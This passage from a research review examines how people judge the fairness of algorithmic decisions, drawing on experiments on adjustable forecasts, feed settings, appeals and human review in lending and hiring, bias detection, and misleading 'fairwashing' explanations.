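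The experiment can't separate these explanations. Every group went through the phases in the same order, and no comparison group rated the division three times without being able to change it. Ratings could have risen partly because participants got used to the result or guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The chance to adjust the division also came with a group discussion, which might have raised the ratings by itself. *The Fairness Fair* (2023), a paper on methods of fair division, attributes participants' higher satisfaction to the sheer "sense of control and agency", but the experiment doesn't support a claim that specific. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning groups to adjust the division, discuss it, do both or do neither.

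Outcome control was also easy to offer in this setting because the groups were dividing snacks among themselves and had little to lose, whereas a bank could hardly let applicants overturn its decisions to reject them.

Even in this friendly setting, the displayed points made some people reluctant to object. In one group, a participant with a single item wanted to give it to someone who valued it more. The other person agreed, but a third pointed out how far the giver's total would fall. The intended receiver became uncomfortable, and the group kept the original division. In another group, a woman who was unhappy with her item found it hard to say so because everyone could see it was her second choice.

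### Small adjustments to a forecast

The best-known experiments on adjusting an algorithm's output measured whether people would use it, not whether they considered it fair. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to estimate the percentile ranks of 20 high school students on a standardised maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. Most participants had to choose in advance between using their own estimates and using those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied how much participants who chose the model could change its estimates.

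| Experiment | Permitted changes | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | None | 32% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 estimates | 73% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on every estimate | 76% |
| Online | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

Moving an estimate by two percentiles does little to correct a model that is typically off by 17.5. Participants limited to two percentiles still chose the model about as often as those who could move estimates by ten, and on average they moved them by only 1.3. A wish to correct the model's errors can't easily explain this, unless people greatly overrated what a small correction would achieve.

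In a third experiment, 818 people first worked with a method that the researchers had assigned to them. Those who could adjust the model's estimates were more satisfied than those who had to accept them, and they were about equally satisfied whether they could change the estimates freely or by at most 10 percentiles. In a second round, participants chose their method. The average error was 18.2 percentiles for people who left the model's estimates unchanged, 17.9 for those who made limited adjustments, 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own judgment. Adjusting the estimates therefore made them less accurate only when people could change them freely.

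People are also more willing to use another person's estimates when they can adjust them. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a model's estimates and others another person's. Being able to adjust the estimates by up to five percentiles raised the share of participants who chose to use them from 46% to 69% for the model and from 21% to 41% for the other person.

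The participants in these experiments used the forecasts, and the students whose results they estimated had no say. In the loan example, the participants correspond to the bank's staff, not to the woman applying. A loan officer who can move a score by two points may become much more willing to use the software, but the applicant gains no control and may never learn that the officer can change her score.

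Later experiments mostly support the main finding. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted the hourly demand for rental bikes. When participants could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, 74% chose to use it, compared with 51% when they could not. Some participants also saw graphs of how the model used temperature, time of day and other inputs. Of these, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The graphs may still have had an effect too small for the study to detect, since Bohlen and colleagues calculate that detecting a small effect on accuracy would have taken well over a thousand people.

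Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, compared outcome control with process control. They only partly confirmed the earlier results on outcome control. For process control, letting people choose which kind of algorithm to train made them more willing to use the model, but letting them change its inputs did not. Combining process and outcome control worked no better than either alone.

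Thibaut and Walker's theory treats control over the evidence as central. Choosing which variables go into a model is very different from presenting one's own case, so the result for inputs doesn't necessarily contradict the theory. The woman who missed payments in hospital wants to have the bank consider one fact about her, not to redesign the scoring system.

### Settings in feeds and recommender systems

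Many people control algorithms in everyday life through the settings of social media feeds and recommender systems. Experiments on these settings mainly measure satisfaction or a sense of control, which are not the same as fairness. For example, a user can find a feed dull without feeling treated unfairly.

In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) found that people were more satisfied with a feed that had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When a feed didn't match their expectations, users often took responsibility for it, much as some of Lee's participants blamed their own inputs. A company could exploit this by offering settings that satisfy people without correcting anything.

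But the effect may be much smaller than it first seemed. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 762 US adults, mostly recruited through a random sample of households. Participants browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had a fake slider that showed a random selection, and others had no slider. Having a slider raised satisfaction by an estimated 0.13 points on a 7-point scale, compared with about one point in the 2018 study. A follow-up with 123 regular Twitter users also found only a small effect.

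About 30% of the people who had a slider used it. Using the fake one raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. But Hsu and colleagues found no sign that a slider helped people who didn't use it. This is evidence that offering control isn't enough, at least for a feed. It also suggests another interpretation of the food experiment, in which most groups kept the original division but participants could try out alternatives first. Perhaps people need to use a control before it affects their judgement, even if they end up changing nothing.

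A sense of control doesn't always make people more satisfied. *Out of control?*, an experiment with 248 users of a news recommender, reports that adding settings made people feel more in control but no more satisfied with the system. Few of them used the settings much. In *Beyond Centralization* (2026), a trial of a recommender that users could configure, participants made 248 changes to their settings and rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5 on average. The trial shows that people will use such controls, but we can't tell from the average rating whether the controls made them more satisfied.

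Explaining a recommender without letting people change it may backfire. *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System* (2024) describes an experiment that gave 161 people different amounts of information and control. Information alone did not give them a sense of agency, and may have made them feel more powerless than seeing only the recommendations. Combining information with controls increased their sense of agency, particularly when they could directly influence the recommendations. Lee and colleagues likewise warn that transparency can backfire when people have no control or voice.

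*Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) tested transparency and control together in a prototype with visible, adjustable settings. Participants rated it far higher on both than the systems they already used. The effect sizes were 0.88 and 0.87, on a measure that reaches 1 when every difference favours the prototype. But they were comparing a new design with their memories of other products, and they may have guessed which answer the designers wanted.

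*CTRL-Rec* (2025) offers a better comparison because participants tried two versions of the same film recommender. Both had filters, and one also let people describe in their own words what they wanted to see. Satisfaction with the recommendations averaged 5.7 out of 7 with this feature and 4.9 without it. The perceived value of the filters fell from 6.1 to 4.2 once people could also use plain language. People can therefore value a control less once they have a better one, and a company won't discover this by asking only about the settings it already offers.

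## Appeals, opting out and human involvement

A bank that doesn't let applicants change a result themselves can still let them challenge a refusal or ask for a loan officer to decide instead of the software. It can also have staff check the software's decisions. Studies differ on how much human involvement adds to perceived fairness, partly because the term can describe someone who makes every decision or someone who rarely looks at one.

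### Who has the final say

| Arrangement | How it works | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | The applicant challenges a decision after the bank has made it. | Whoever reviews the case, which may be a person or the same software |
| Opt-out | The applicant asks for a human assessment before the software decides. | A loan officer |
| Recourse | The applicant learns what to change, changes it and applies again. | The software, as before |
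| Human review | Staff check the software's decisions, whether or not an applicant asks. | The staff, if they can overrule the software |

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish appeals, which try to change a past decision, from recourse, which tries to change a future one. In their example, a CV filter rejects a job applicant, who then learns that one more internship would have got her an interview. This is useful if the rejection was right, but it doesn't help her if the software misread her CV. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, note that lawyers use "recourse" to mean righting a wrong, for example through compensation.

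The woman the bank refused needs an appeal more than recourse, because she can't undo her missed payments. Whether an appeal would help depends on what the reviewer is allowed to consider. She will score −10 again if the bank puts the same facts through the same formula, but if the reviewer can disregard the three missed payments, her score rises 15 points to 5 and she gets the loan.

Laws also differ in who they give authority to. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) compares three sets of rules. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a qualified right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions, and rights to human intervention and to contest the result. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of certain recruitment systems, but applicants can't invoke that oversight themselves.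 New York City requires a bias audit of hiring tools and a notice telling applicants how to request an alternative process, but employers don't have to provide one. According to Lyons and colleagues, official guidance on the GDPR suggests that the organisation should review its own decision, but doesn't specify how.

### Kim's refused loan

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested appeals, explanations and human review in one preregistered experiment. The researchers first asked 58 people what they would contest about a refused home loan. Twenty-eight named the facts the bank had used or the weight it gave them, and ten objected to the use of an AI. The researchers then designed one type of appeal for each complaint.

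In the main experiment, 267 people read about Kim, a loan applicant of unstated age and gender. Kim applies on a bank's website and gets a refusal by email a few hours later. The researchers varied four features.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Explanation | None, or the weight of each fact and the changes that would have led to approval |
| Human review | None, or an employee checks the case if the software's confidence is low |
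| Appeal | None; or Kim can object and add information, and the same system decides again; or a new employee makes a fresh decision from the original information |
| Purpose of the loan | A house or a holiday |

This gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 versions, and each participant read one. Only about 11 people read each version, but the main comparisons pool several versions. For example, the researchers compared 134 people who had read an explanation with 133 who hadn't.

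In the loan experiment where explanations had a large effect on informational fairness (partial eta squared 0.22), the chance to appeal raised perceived procedural fairness (0.14, a large effect by the usual convention). Human review had no detectable effect on procedural fairness (p = 0.95), and a Bayesian analysis found the data about seven times as likely if human review made no difference as if it made one. None of these results depended on the purpose of the loan, although participants considered the house loan much more important than the holiday loan (1.70 against 0.38 on a scale from −3 to 3).

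Appeals raised the procedural fairness score partly because one of its seven items is about whether the decision can be corrected. The effect on that item alone was very large (0.46). A bank that introduces appeals would score higher on this item even if nobody thought better of the rest of the process. The items on Kim's voice and influence are more informative.

| Average rating (−3 to 3) | No appeal | Same system, new information | New human decision |
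|---|---|---|---|
| Kim has a voice in the process | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim has influence over the result | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

Appeals raised the rating for voice by about a point, but participants still tended to disagree that Kim had a say, whichever appeal the bank offered. In their comments, many wanted Kim to be able to discuss or negotiate the decision with someone.

The comments may also explain why human review made no difference. Participants asked for more human involvement (75 of 267) whether or not an employee already checked uncertain cases, and 13 wrote that a human should always make the final decision. Others liked the software because it was fast (47) or because it kept human prejudice out (39). Adding human review slightly lowered ratings for consistency and lack of bias. Human review may therefore have made the process seem more flexible to some people and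 less impartial to others.

Participants valued the appeal about equally with and without an explanation, although some legal scholars argue that people need one to contest a decision effectively. Participants may have overlooked a real need because they didn't have to write an appeal themselves. But the usual explanations may not help much with an appeal. Huang and Grote argue that telling people what would have changed the result seldom exposes errors in the data. If the bank still listed a debt that the woman had already repaid, a letter telling her that she needed to earn £38,000 wouldn't reveal the mistake. They propose letting people ask the system a limited number of "what if" questions, so that she could check what it would decide given her true debts.

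### Different appeals, and appeals that don't help

Yurrita and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two appeals in overall procedural fairness, though participants rated the new human decision as more ethical. They contrast this with a 2022 experiment by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues, in which each participant rated several types of appeal. Those participants considered an appeal with new information the fairest, because it gave the person a voice. When they had to make trade-offs, they cared more about the type of review and how long it took than about who carried it out. People who compare several appeals may notice differences that people who read about only one would miss.

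In another experiment, *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested several ways of appealing a social media platform's automated decisions about users' content. None of them improved perceptions of fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or people's feeling of control, compared with having no appeal.

This may be because participants objected in their appeals not only to the decisions, but also to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system, which a reviewer of one post can't do much about. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) mentions Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended while it had a "real name" policy. A successful appeal can restore one such account, but the policy would still apply to the next person whose name looks unusual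 to a moderator. Kim's bank, by contrast, used facts that most participants considered reasonable grounds for a loan decision, so there was less to object to beyond the decision itself.

Real appeals can also be worse than the ones in experiments. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many had trouble appealing. They often got no instructions on how to start, and some never received a reply.

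### What job seekers choose

Participants in Kim's case could approve of every safeguard without giving anything up. Wang and colleagues tested trade-offs in a preregistered conjoint experiment in mid-2026, in which 1,919 US job seekers each compared eight pairs of hiring systems and chose which they would rather have evaluate them. Three-quarters said an AI had evaluated them before. The researchers independently varied the decision-maker, four safeguards and the share of qualified applicants that the system wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%).

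| Feature | Change in the probability of choosing the system |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 points |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | +25.7 points |
| Appeal (a human reviews the case again after a rejection) | +15.6 points |
| Opt-out (a human evaluation from the start, on request) | +12.9 points |
| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 points |
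| Independent bias audit | +6.8 points |
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | +28.5 points |

The 95% confidence interval for each safeguard extends only about one point either way. Adding a human decision-maker in either form was worth 27.2 points on average, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from the value of cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. A system that lets a human decide but rejects 30 of every 100 qualified applicants was therefore about as attractive as an AI that decides alone and rejects 10. These are averages, so a typical job seeker might not accept exactly that trade.

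The bias audit came last by a clear margin. Wang and colleagues had predicted this, because an audit examines results across groups and gives a rejected applicant nothing she can use. But respondents also learned very little about the audit. The table listed it only as "available", without showing what it had found or whether the employer had acted on the findings. In the Haifa experiments, by contrast, the certificate showed that the software had passed. The low value is consistent with the poll in which 66% of Americans supported bias testing before use, because people can favour audits when asked about them alone and still prefer a safeguard that would help them personally.

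Respondents chose between systems, which isn't the same as rating their fairness. They also rated how acceptable each system was, and the features ranked in a similar order. However, every safeguard appeared to have no drawbacks, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. The sample came from an online panel and doesn't represent all American job seekers.

An employer can't learn much about these preferences from the number of applications it gets. On average, respondents were more willing to apply to employers that use AI in hiring (3.24 on a 5-point scale) than to agree that these employers have the right to decide this way (2.85). About 8% doubted that right but intended to apply anyway.

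### Correcting mistakes or showing respect

An appeal might matter because it can correct a mistake or because it shows respect. Wang and colleagues tried to separate these two reasons by checking whether safeguards became more valuable as the system made more mistakes.

A calculation shows how large that change should be if appeals matter only because they correct errors. Suppose an appeal reverses half of the system's wrongful rejections of qualified applicants. It would then help five people out of every 100 at the lowest error rate and 15 at the highest. In the experiment, each percentage point cut from the rate of wrongful rejections raised the probability that people chose a system by about 1.4 points. The appeal should therefore raise that probability by about 7 points at the lowest error rate and 21 at the highest, a difference of 14.

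This table shows what happened instead.

| Feature | Change in its value as wrongful rejections rise from 10% to 30% | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.1 points | −2.0 to 2.2 |
| Opt-out | +0.5 | −1.6 to 2.6 |
| Explanation | +1.0 | −1.1 to 3.0 |
| Bias audit | +1.2 | −0.9 to 3.2 |
| Human decision-maker | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 |

If an appeal reverses a share q of wrongful rejections, its value should grow by q × 28.5 points. An increase of at most 2.2 points implies that respondents expected appeals to reverse fewer than 8% of them. At that rate, an appeal would be worth only about one point at the lowest error rate, but respondents valued it at 15, so the simple version of the error-correction theory doesn't fit the data.

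The researchers had decided in advance to treat a change of less than five points in either direction as negligible. Appeals, opt-outs and audits all passed this test, but the result is much firmer for appeals than for the audit. The test is lenient for the audit because it was worth only about seven points to begin with, so its value could have grown by nearly half and still passed.

The value of a human decision-maker was 28.5 percentage points at an AI error rate of 10%, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. If people valued humans for correcting the AI's errors, it should have risen with the error rate. Wang and colleagues don't conclude that humans lose their appeal as the AI makes more errors, because the decline was no longer reliable in a model that measures changes in odds instead of percentage points. Respondents also slightly preferred a human who decides after seeing the AI's suggestions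 to one who sees only the applicants that the AI has passed. Only the first can accept someone the AI would have rejected, yet this preference didn't grow with the error rate, which also counts against the error-correction explanation.

It doesn't follow that people value appeals mainly as a sign of respect, because nobody measured respect. Respondents may have trusted appeals less at an employer whose system made more mistakes, which would offset the greater usefulness of appeals there. Or they may have imagined themselves already rejected. An applicant who is sure she deserves an interview wants an appeal to correct her own rejection, largely regardless of how often the system wrongly rejects other people.

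Some respondents may also have counted the safeguards without considering how they interact. The opt-out had the same effect whether the AI decided alone or a human already made the decision. A right to a human evaluation should matter less to someone who is already getting a human decision, unless she wants to keep the AI out altogether. The researchers had expected both the opt-out and the appeal to have a larger effect with a human already involved, since a human could act on what the applicant said. The appeal's effect was 2.5 points larger in that case, but this difference also disappeared in the model based on odds.

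Older research supports both sides. Wang and colleagues cite a 1990 study in which having a say made a decision seem fairer even when it came too late to change anything. A wish to correct errors can't easily explain that result. They also cite a 2022 study in which people wanted to understand an AI's decisions at every level of accuracy, but rated this as less important when the AI was more accurate. We would expect that if people wanted explanations partly to catch mistakes. An experiment could test the two reasons by telling applicants how often appeals succeed and, separately, whether the reviewer will listen to them. If applicants value a polite review that almost never changes anything nearly as much as an effective one, correction can't be the main reason they value appeals.

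### Why a human matters in one study and not in another

Human review made no difference in Kim's case, but a human decision-maker mattered more to the job seekers than any other safeguard. The two experiments differed in at least three ways. The bank employee in Kim's case stepped in only when the software was unsure, while the recruiter made the decision. The people who read Kim's case were observers rating a single case, while the job seekers were choosing for themselves and compared two systems side by side.

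In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) also had observers judge single cases, but they changed the human's role. Their experiment was based on a system that Amsterdam's city government had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. The 223 participants read that an AI either sent the owner a warning letter or flagged the property for a civil servant, who then decided. Participants rated the process 1.25 points fairer on a 7-point scale (21% of its range) when the civil servant decided. They also considered the human and AI together more capable, honest and caring than the AI alone, though the pair's average rating for caring was still below the midpoint.

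This suggests that the human's role matters a lot, but the comparison is imperfect because sending warnings to property owners is a different task from lending money. Participants also answered 17 questions about the decision-maker's ability, goodwill and integrity before they rated fairness, which probably made them pay more attention to who was deciding. Yurrita and colleagues name this change of method as a possible reason for the new result.

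Hermstrüwer and Langenbach varied the human's role in a single experiment. Each of their 1,598 US participants read about one of four arrangements in three settings and rated its fairness from 1 to 7, without learning the result of any case.

| Arrangement | Police searches | School admissions | Refugee placement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Algorithm advises, human always analyses the case too | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.30 | 5.20 |
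| Human usually relies on the algorithm and sometimes analyses the case | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone, with no human override | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

A human who always analysed the case raised the average rating by 0.56 points compared with the algorithm alone, or 9% of the scale's range. A human who usually followed the algorithm raised it by only 0.20. People were randomly assigned an arrangement to read about, so this is the best evidence that they care what the human does. It also fits the result for Kim's loan, because an employee who checks only uncertain cases resembles the official who usually follows the algorithm. An effect of 0.20 points would have been easy to miss with 267 participants.

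Participants expected the most accurate assessments when the algorithm advised and the human always did a separate analysis. This explains much of why they rated that arrangement above a human alone. It doesn't explain why they rated the algorithm alone lowest, since they expected it to be about as accurate as a human. Ratings also varied by setting. For police searches, participants rated an officer deciding alone no better than the algorithm. This resembles the finding about Black respondents who preferred a traffic camera to White officers.

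The difference between observers and applicants seems less important, though no experiment has isolated it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants whether they would want the procedure if the decision affected them and whether they would want it for the public, and the answers didn't seem to differ. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, staff review made no reliable difference even to people judging their own results, so having something at stake evidently isn't enough to make a human reviewer matter.

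Comparing options side by side probably increases the effect. Yurrita and colleagues describe a 2021 study of public employees by Rosanna Nagtegaal. For complex decisions, combining a human with an algorithm had an advantage only when participants saw the alternatives together, not when each participant judged one. Forced choices can also make a small preference look large. If everyone thinks a human decision is 0.2 points fairer and the two systems are otherwise identical, everyone will choose the human. The 27 points in the job-seeker experiment and the 0.56 points in the public-sector one could therefore come from preferences of similar strength.

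To measure each influence, researchers would need to assign people to one of two conditions, a human who checks uncertain cases or a human who decides every case, and have half of each group rate one system while the other half compares two. They would also need to describe what reviewers do in practice. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which human reviewers deferred to the recommendations they were supposed to check, or made decisions less accurate by intervening. A job seeker who reads "AI suggests, human decides" may picture a recruiter reading her whole application, even if the recruiter only approves a ranked list.

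## Whether people notice real bias and whether disclosures can mislead them

If a job seeker expects more human review than she will get, her fairness rating is based on a mistaken idea of the system. Researchers can check whether fairness ratings are accurate only when they know how biased the system is, usually because they built it.

### Two possible errors

People can misjudge an AI system by calling a biased one fair or an unbiased one unfair. Someone who calls every system unfair avoids the first error but makes the second about every unbiased system. Suppose 20 of 100 banks use a biased system, and the public calls 60% of the biased systems and 40% of the unbiased ones unfair. A regulator who inspects every bank the public complains about would visit 12 banks with a biased system and 32 without one, and would miss the other 8 banks with a biased system. Only 27% of the inspections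 would find bias, compared with about 20% if the regulator chose banks at random.

Most of the experiments below showed people only biased systems, so they can measure how often people miss bias but not how often people see bias that isn't there.

Whether a judgement about fairness is mistaken also depends on the criterion used. In the earlier loan example, error rates were equal across groups but approval rates weren't. Someone who calls that bank unfair may care more about approval rates. They are mistaken only if they believe something false, such as that the bank wrongly refuses a larger share of good borrowers in one group than in the other.

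### Skewed training data

Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, tested whether people notice bias in an AI system's training data. They showed 769 people a prototype that recognises emotions from faces, along with the photographs used to train it. In one experiment, the happy faces were mostly White and the sad ones mostly Black, so the system could learn to treat race as a sign of emotion. In another, some participants saw only White faces for both emotions. The third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and White participants, used these sets of photographs, their opposites, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated.

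According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most participants in each of three experiments noticed no bias when asked whether the AI system treated every racial group equally. They typically began to notice bias when the system made mistakes, such as misreading Black people's expressions while reading White people's correctly. Black participants were more likely than White participants to see a problem in the photographs, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

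Some of the others may not have seen the pattern, and some may have seen it without realising that it would affect the system's performance, but it is hard to tell which. A warning that race and emotion overlap would help the first group, but the second would also need to know how the overlap affects performance.

Participants relied on the system's visible mistakes, which is sensible, but a refused loan applicant rarely has that evidence.

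In an experiment with 597 participants, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) found that signs of racial diversity in the training data or among the people who labelled it were associated with higher expectations of fairness and more trust. Those expectations are reasonable because diverse data can improve a system, but a company can advertise diverse data without checking the system's results. Inviting feedback also increased participants' sense of agency, which was associated with more trusting behaviour.

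### The same decisions with different words highlighted

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, kept an AI system's decisions the same and changed only the explanation. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a small bonus for every correct answer. The AI recommended an answer for each biography and was correct on eight of the 14. Its six mistakes followed gender stereotypes. It classified three of the four women professors as teachers and three of the four men teachers as professors.

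A third of the participants saw no explanation. Another third saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research", and the rest saw words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "she". The highlights came from two real models. The researchers had trained them on different vocabularies, but both gave the same 14 recommendations.

Participants who saw job-related words rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 out of 5, compared with 2.54 among those who saw gendered words, even though the two systems made the same mistakes about the same people. The difference is a quarter of the scale's range and more than one standard deviation.

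Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings also overrode more of the AI's recommendations, 52% compared with 31% among those who gave the highest. But they overrode right and wrong recommendations alike. Accuracy was 59% without explanations, 57% with job-related words and 58% with gendered words, differences that could easily be due to chance. According to Gallaga's summary (*When Should Humans Override AI?*), people overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when they saw gendered words, but those overrides were no more accurate.

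Highlighting gendered words made the final decisions more equal. Without explanations, participants mistook women professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than men professors. With gendered words highlighted, the gap fell to 9.7 points, because participants mistook women less often and men more often. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap.

The low rating for gendered words may be reasonable, since one of the three fairness questions asked whether it was fair for the AI to consider the highlighted words, and someone who objects to using gender could say no. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the 3.53 that the other system treats men and women more equally. According to the argument in the bail survey by Nyarko and colleagues, a system that uses gender or race can treat people more equally than one that ignores it, so people who judge only by the list of inputs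 could reject the less biased system.

### Bias that hides behind another fact

A model can also discriminate without using gender. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 Americans to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a biased model. The model predicted that 60% of the men but only 40% of the women would. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and attending a women's college made the model less likely to predict repayment. Some participants in each group also saw how much each fact had counted for or against the applicant.

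These explanations led participants to rate the model as less fair to women and men when the profile listed gender, but made no reliable difference when it listed the university. One participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but couldn't tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating.

In both groups, participants who saw explanations accepted fewer women than participants who saw none. In the gender group, those who saw explanations rated the model as less fair but followed it more closely. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people justify a biased prediction instead of questioning it.

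After ten applicants, the researchers disclosed that the model accepted women at only about 65% of the rate for men. They also showed some of the university group a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women. Among participants who received no explanations, only those who also saw this chart rated the model as less fair, and they still didn't accept reliably more women. Combining disclosure with explanations made decisions in the university group more equal, but no more equal than those of people who had received neither. The disclosure had mostly undone the damage from the explanations. One participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

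### True statements that mislead

An organisation can exploit these reactions without lying. Suppose the woman in the loan example had missed one payment instead of three. Her score would be 8 + 6 − 9 − 5 = 0, just enough for a loan. Suppose also that the bank secretly deducts ten points from every woman's score. It can truthfully write that it would have approved her if she earned £38,000, without mentioning that it would have approved a man with her record. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes this tactic and points out that at least one program for generating such explanations lets its user choose which facts the explanations may mention, so a bank could leave out sex and its letters would never reveal the discrimination.

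The bank could also publish a simplified model that imitates its real system but hides the bias. Suppose the real system approves 52 of 100 applicants in group A and 31 of 100 in group B. The imitation rejects ten of the people approved in group A and approves ten of those rejected in group B, so it approves 42 and 41, and the gap shrinks from 21 points to one. It still agrees with the real system on 180 of the 200 applicants, or 90%. A reader told only about the 90% agreement would not know that the real system has a much larger gap. Computer scientists call this fairwashing. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) reports that a program could find such imitations for several kinds of model and four fairness criteria, and that they were much less unfair than the systems they explained while still matching them closely.

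Misleading explanations can fool even experts. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts said whether they would trust a model enough to deploy it. Those who saw how it really worked tended not to trust it, but two misleading explanations led people to trust it. The experts' trust seemed to depend mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation.

Irrelevant facts can lead people to support a biased system. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that every Black man who graduates from law school will fail the bar exam and every other graduate will pass. Because most candidates pass, the model is right 93.7% of the time. Predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8% of the time, so the model must be wrong about most of the Black men.

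The researchers showed 83 people the model's predictions for eight candidates. The first group saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had developed the model. The second also saw accuracy figures. The third saw all of this, plus three similar past candidates and charts of the current candidate's scores. All the added information was correct, but the third group saw the similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions for them. This made it harder to notice that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

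| | Basic information | Plus accuracy figures | Plus charts and similar candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness with respect to race (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Trust in the model (total score) | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |

The third group also followed the model in 83% of cases, compared with 70% in the other two groups. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender. Fewer people did so in the other groups, and nobody worked out the rule.

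The groups were small, and the differences in ratings of gender bias, general bias and ethics weren't reliable. The experiment also had no fair model for comparison. If the extra charts raise the ratings of good and bad models equally, people can still tell which of two models is fairer when both come with the same charts. A company that adds charts only to its worst model would mislead them more.

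Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which explanations with no information about the system could produce about as much trust as real ones. Settings that do nothing can have a similar effect, although the larger repetition of the social media feed experiment found only a small effect.

### Showing the bias during parole decisions

If hiding bias changes people's decisions, showing it might improve them. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans to decide whether to grant parole. Participants didn't need expertise, and equal numbers were Black men, Black women, White men and White women. The cases came from records of defendants assessed by the COMPAS risk tool. The researchers presented each criminal history as belonging to both men and women, and to both Black and White candidates, so neither race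 nor sex helped predict who had reoffended.

Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The order of these three conditions varied. A red line on the chart marked how biased the AI was and against whom, bars showed how much each fact contributed, and a pop-up described the consequences. The researchers had invented the advice and the bias figures. The AI recommended parole for half the candidates in every group, whether or not they had reoffended, so its advice was right only half the time. Half the charts showed low bias and the rest showed high bias.

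For each participant, the researchers calculated the size of the gap between Black and White candidates, and between men and women, on five measures, regardless of which group fared worse. Seven of the ten gaps shrank significantly over the three conditions.

| Average result | Alone | AI advice | AI advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
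| Gap in accuracy by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap in parole denials by race (points) | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 59% | 57% |
| Ease of use (0–100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that people made fairer decisions with the chart than alone, and marginally fairer decisions than with AI advice only. The chart did not significantly reduce agreement with the AI, their measure of over-reliance (p = 0.305), and it made the platform significantly harder to use. When asked about the chart, participants were right 65% of the time about how much bias it showed and 60% of the time about whom the bias harmed.

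However, the different numbers of decisions could explain the whole improvement in fairness. Suppose an unbiased participant is right about 60% of candidates of either race. When she judges four Black and four White candidates, she may easily be right about three of one group and two of the other, a gap of 25 points. With 16 of each, one extra correct answer makes a gap of only about six points. Because the researchers ignored the direction of the gaps, chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out in the average.

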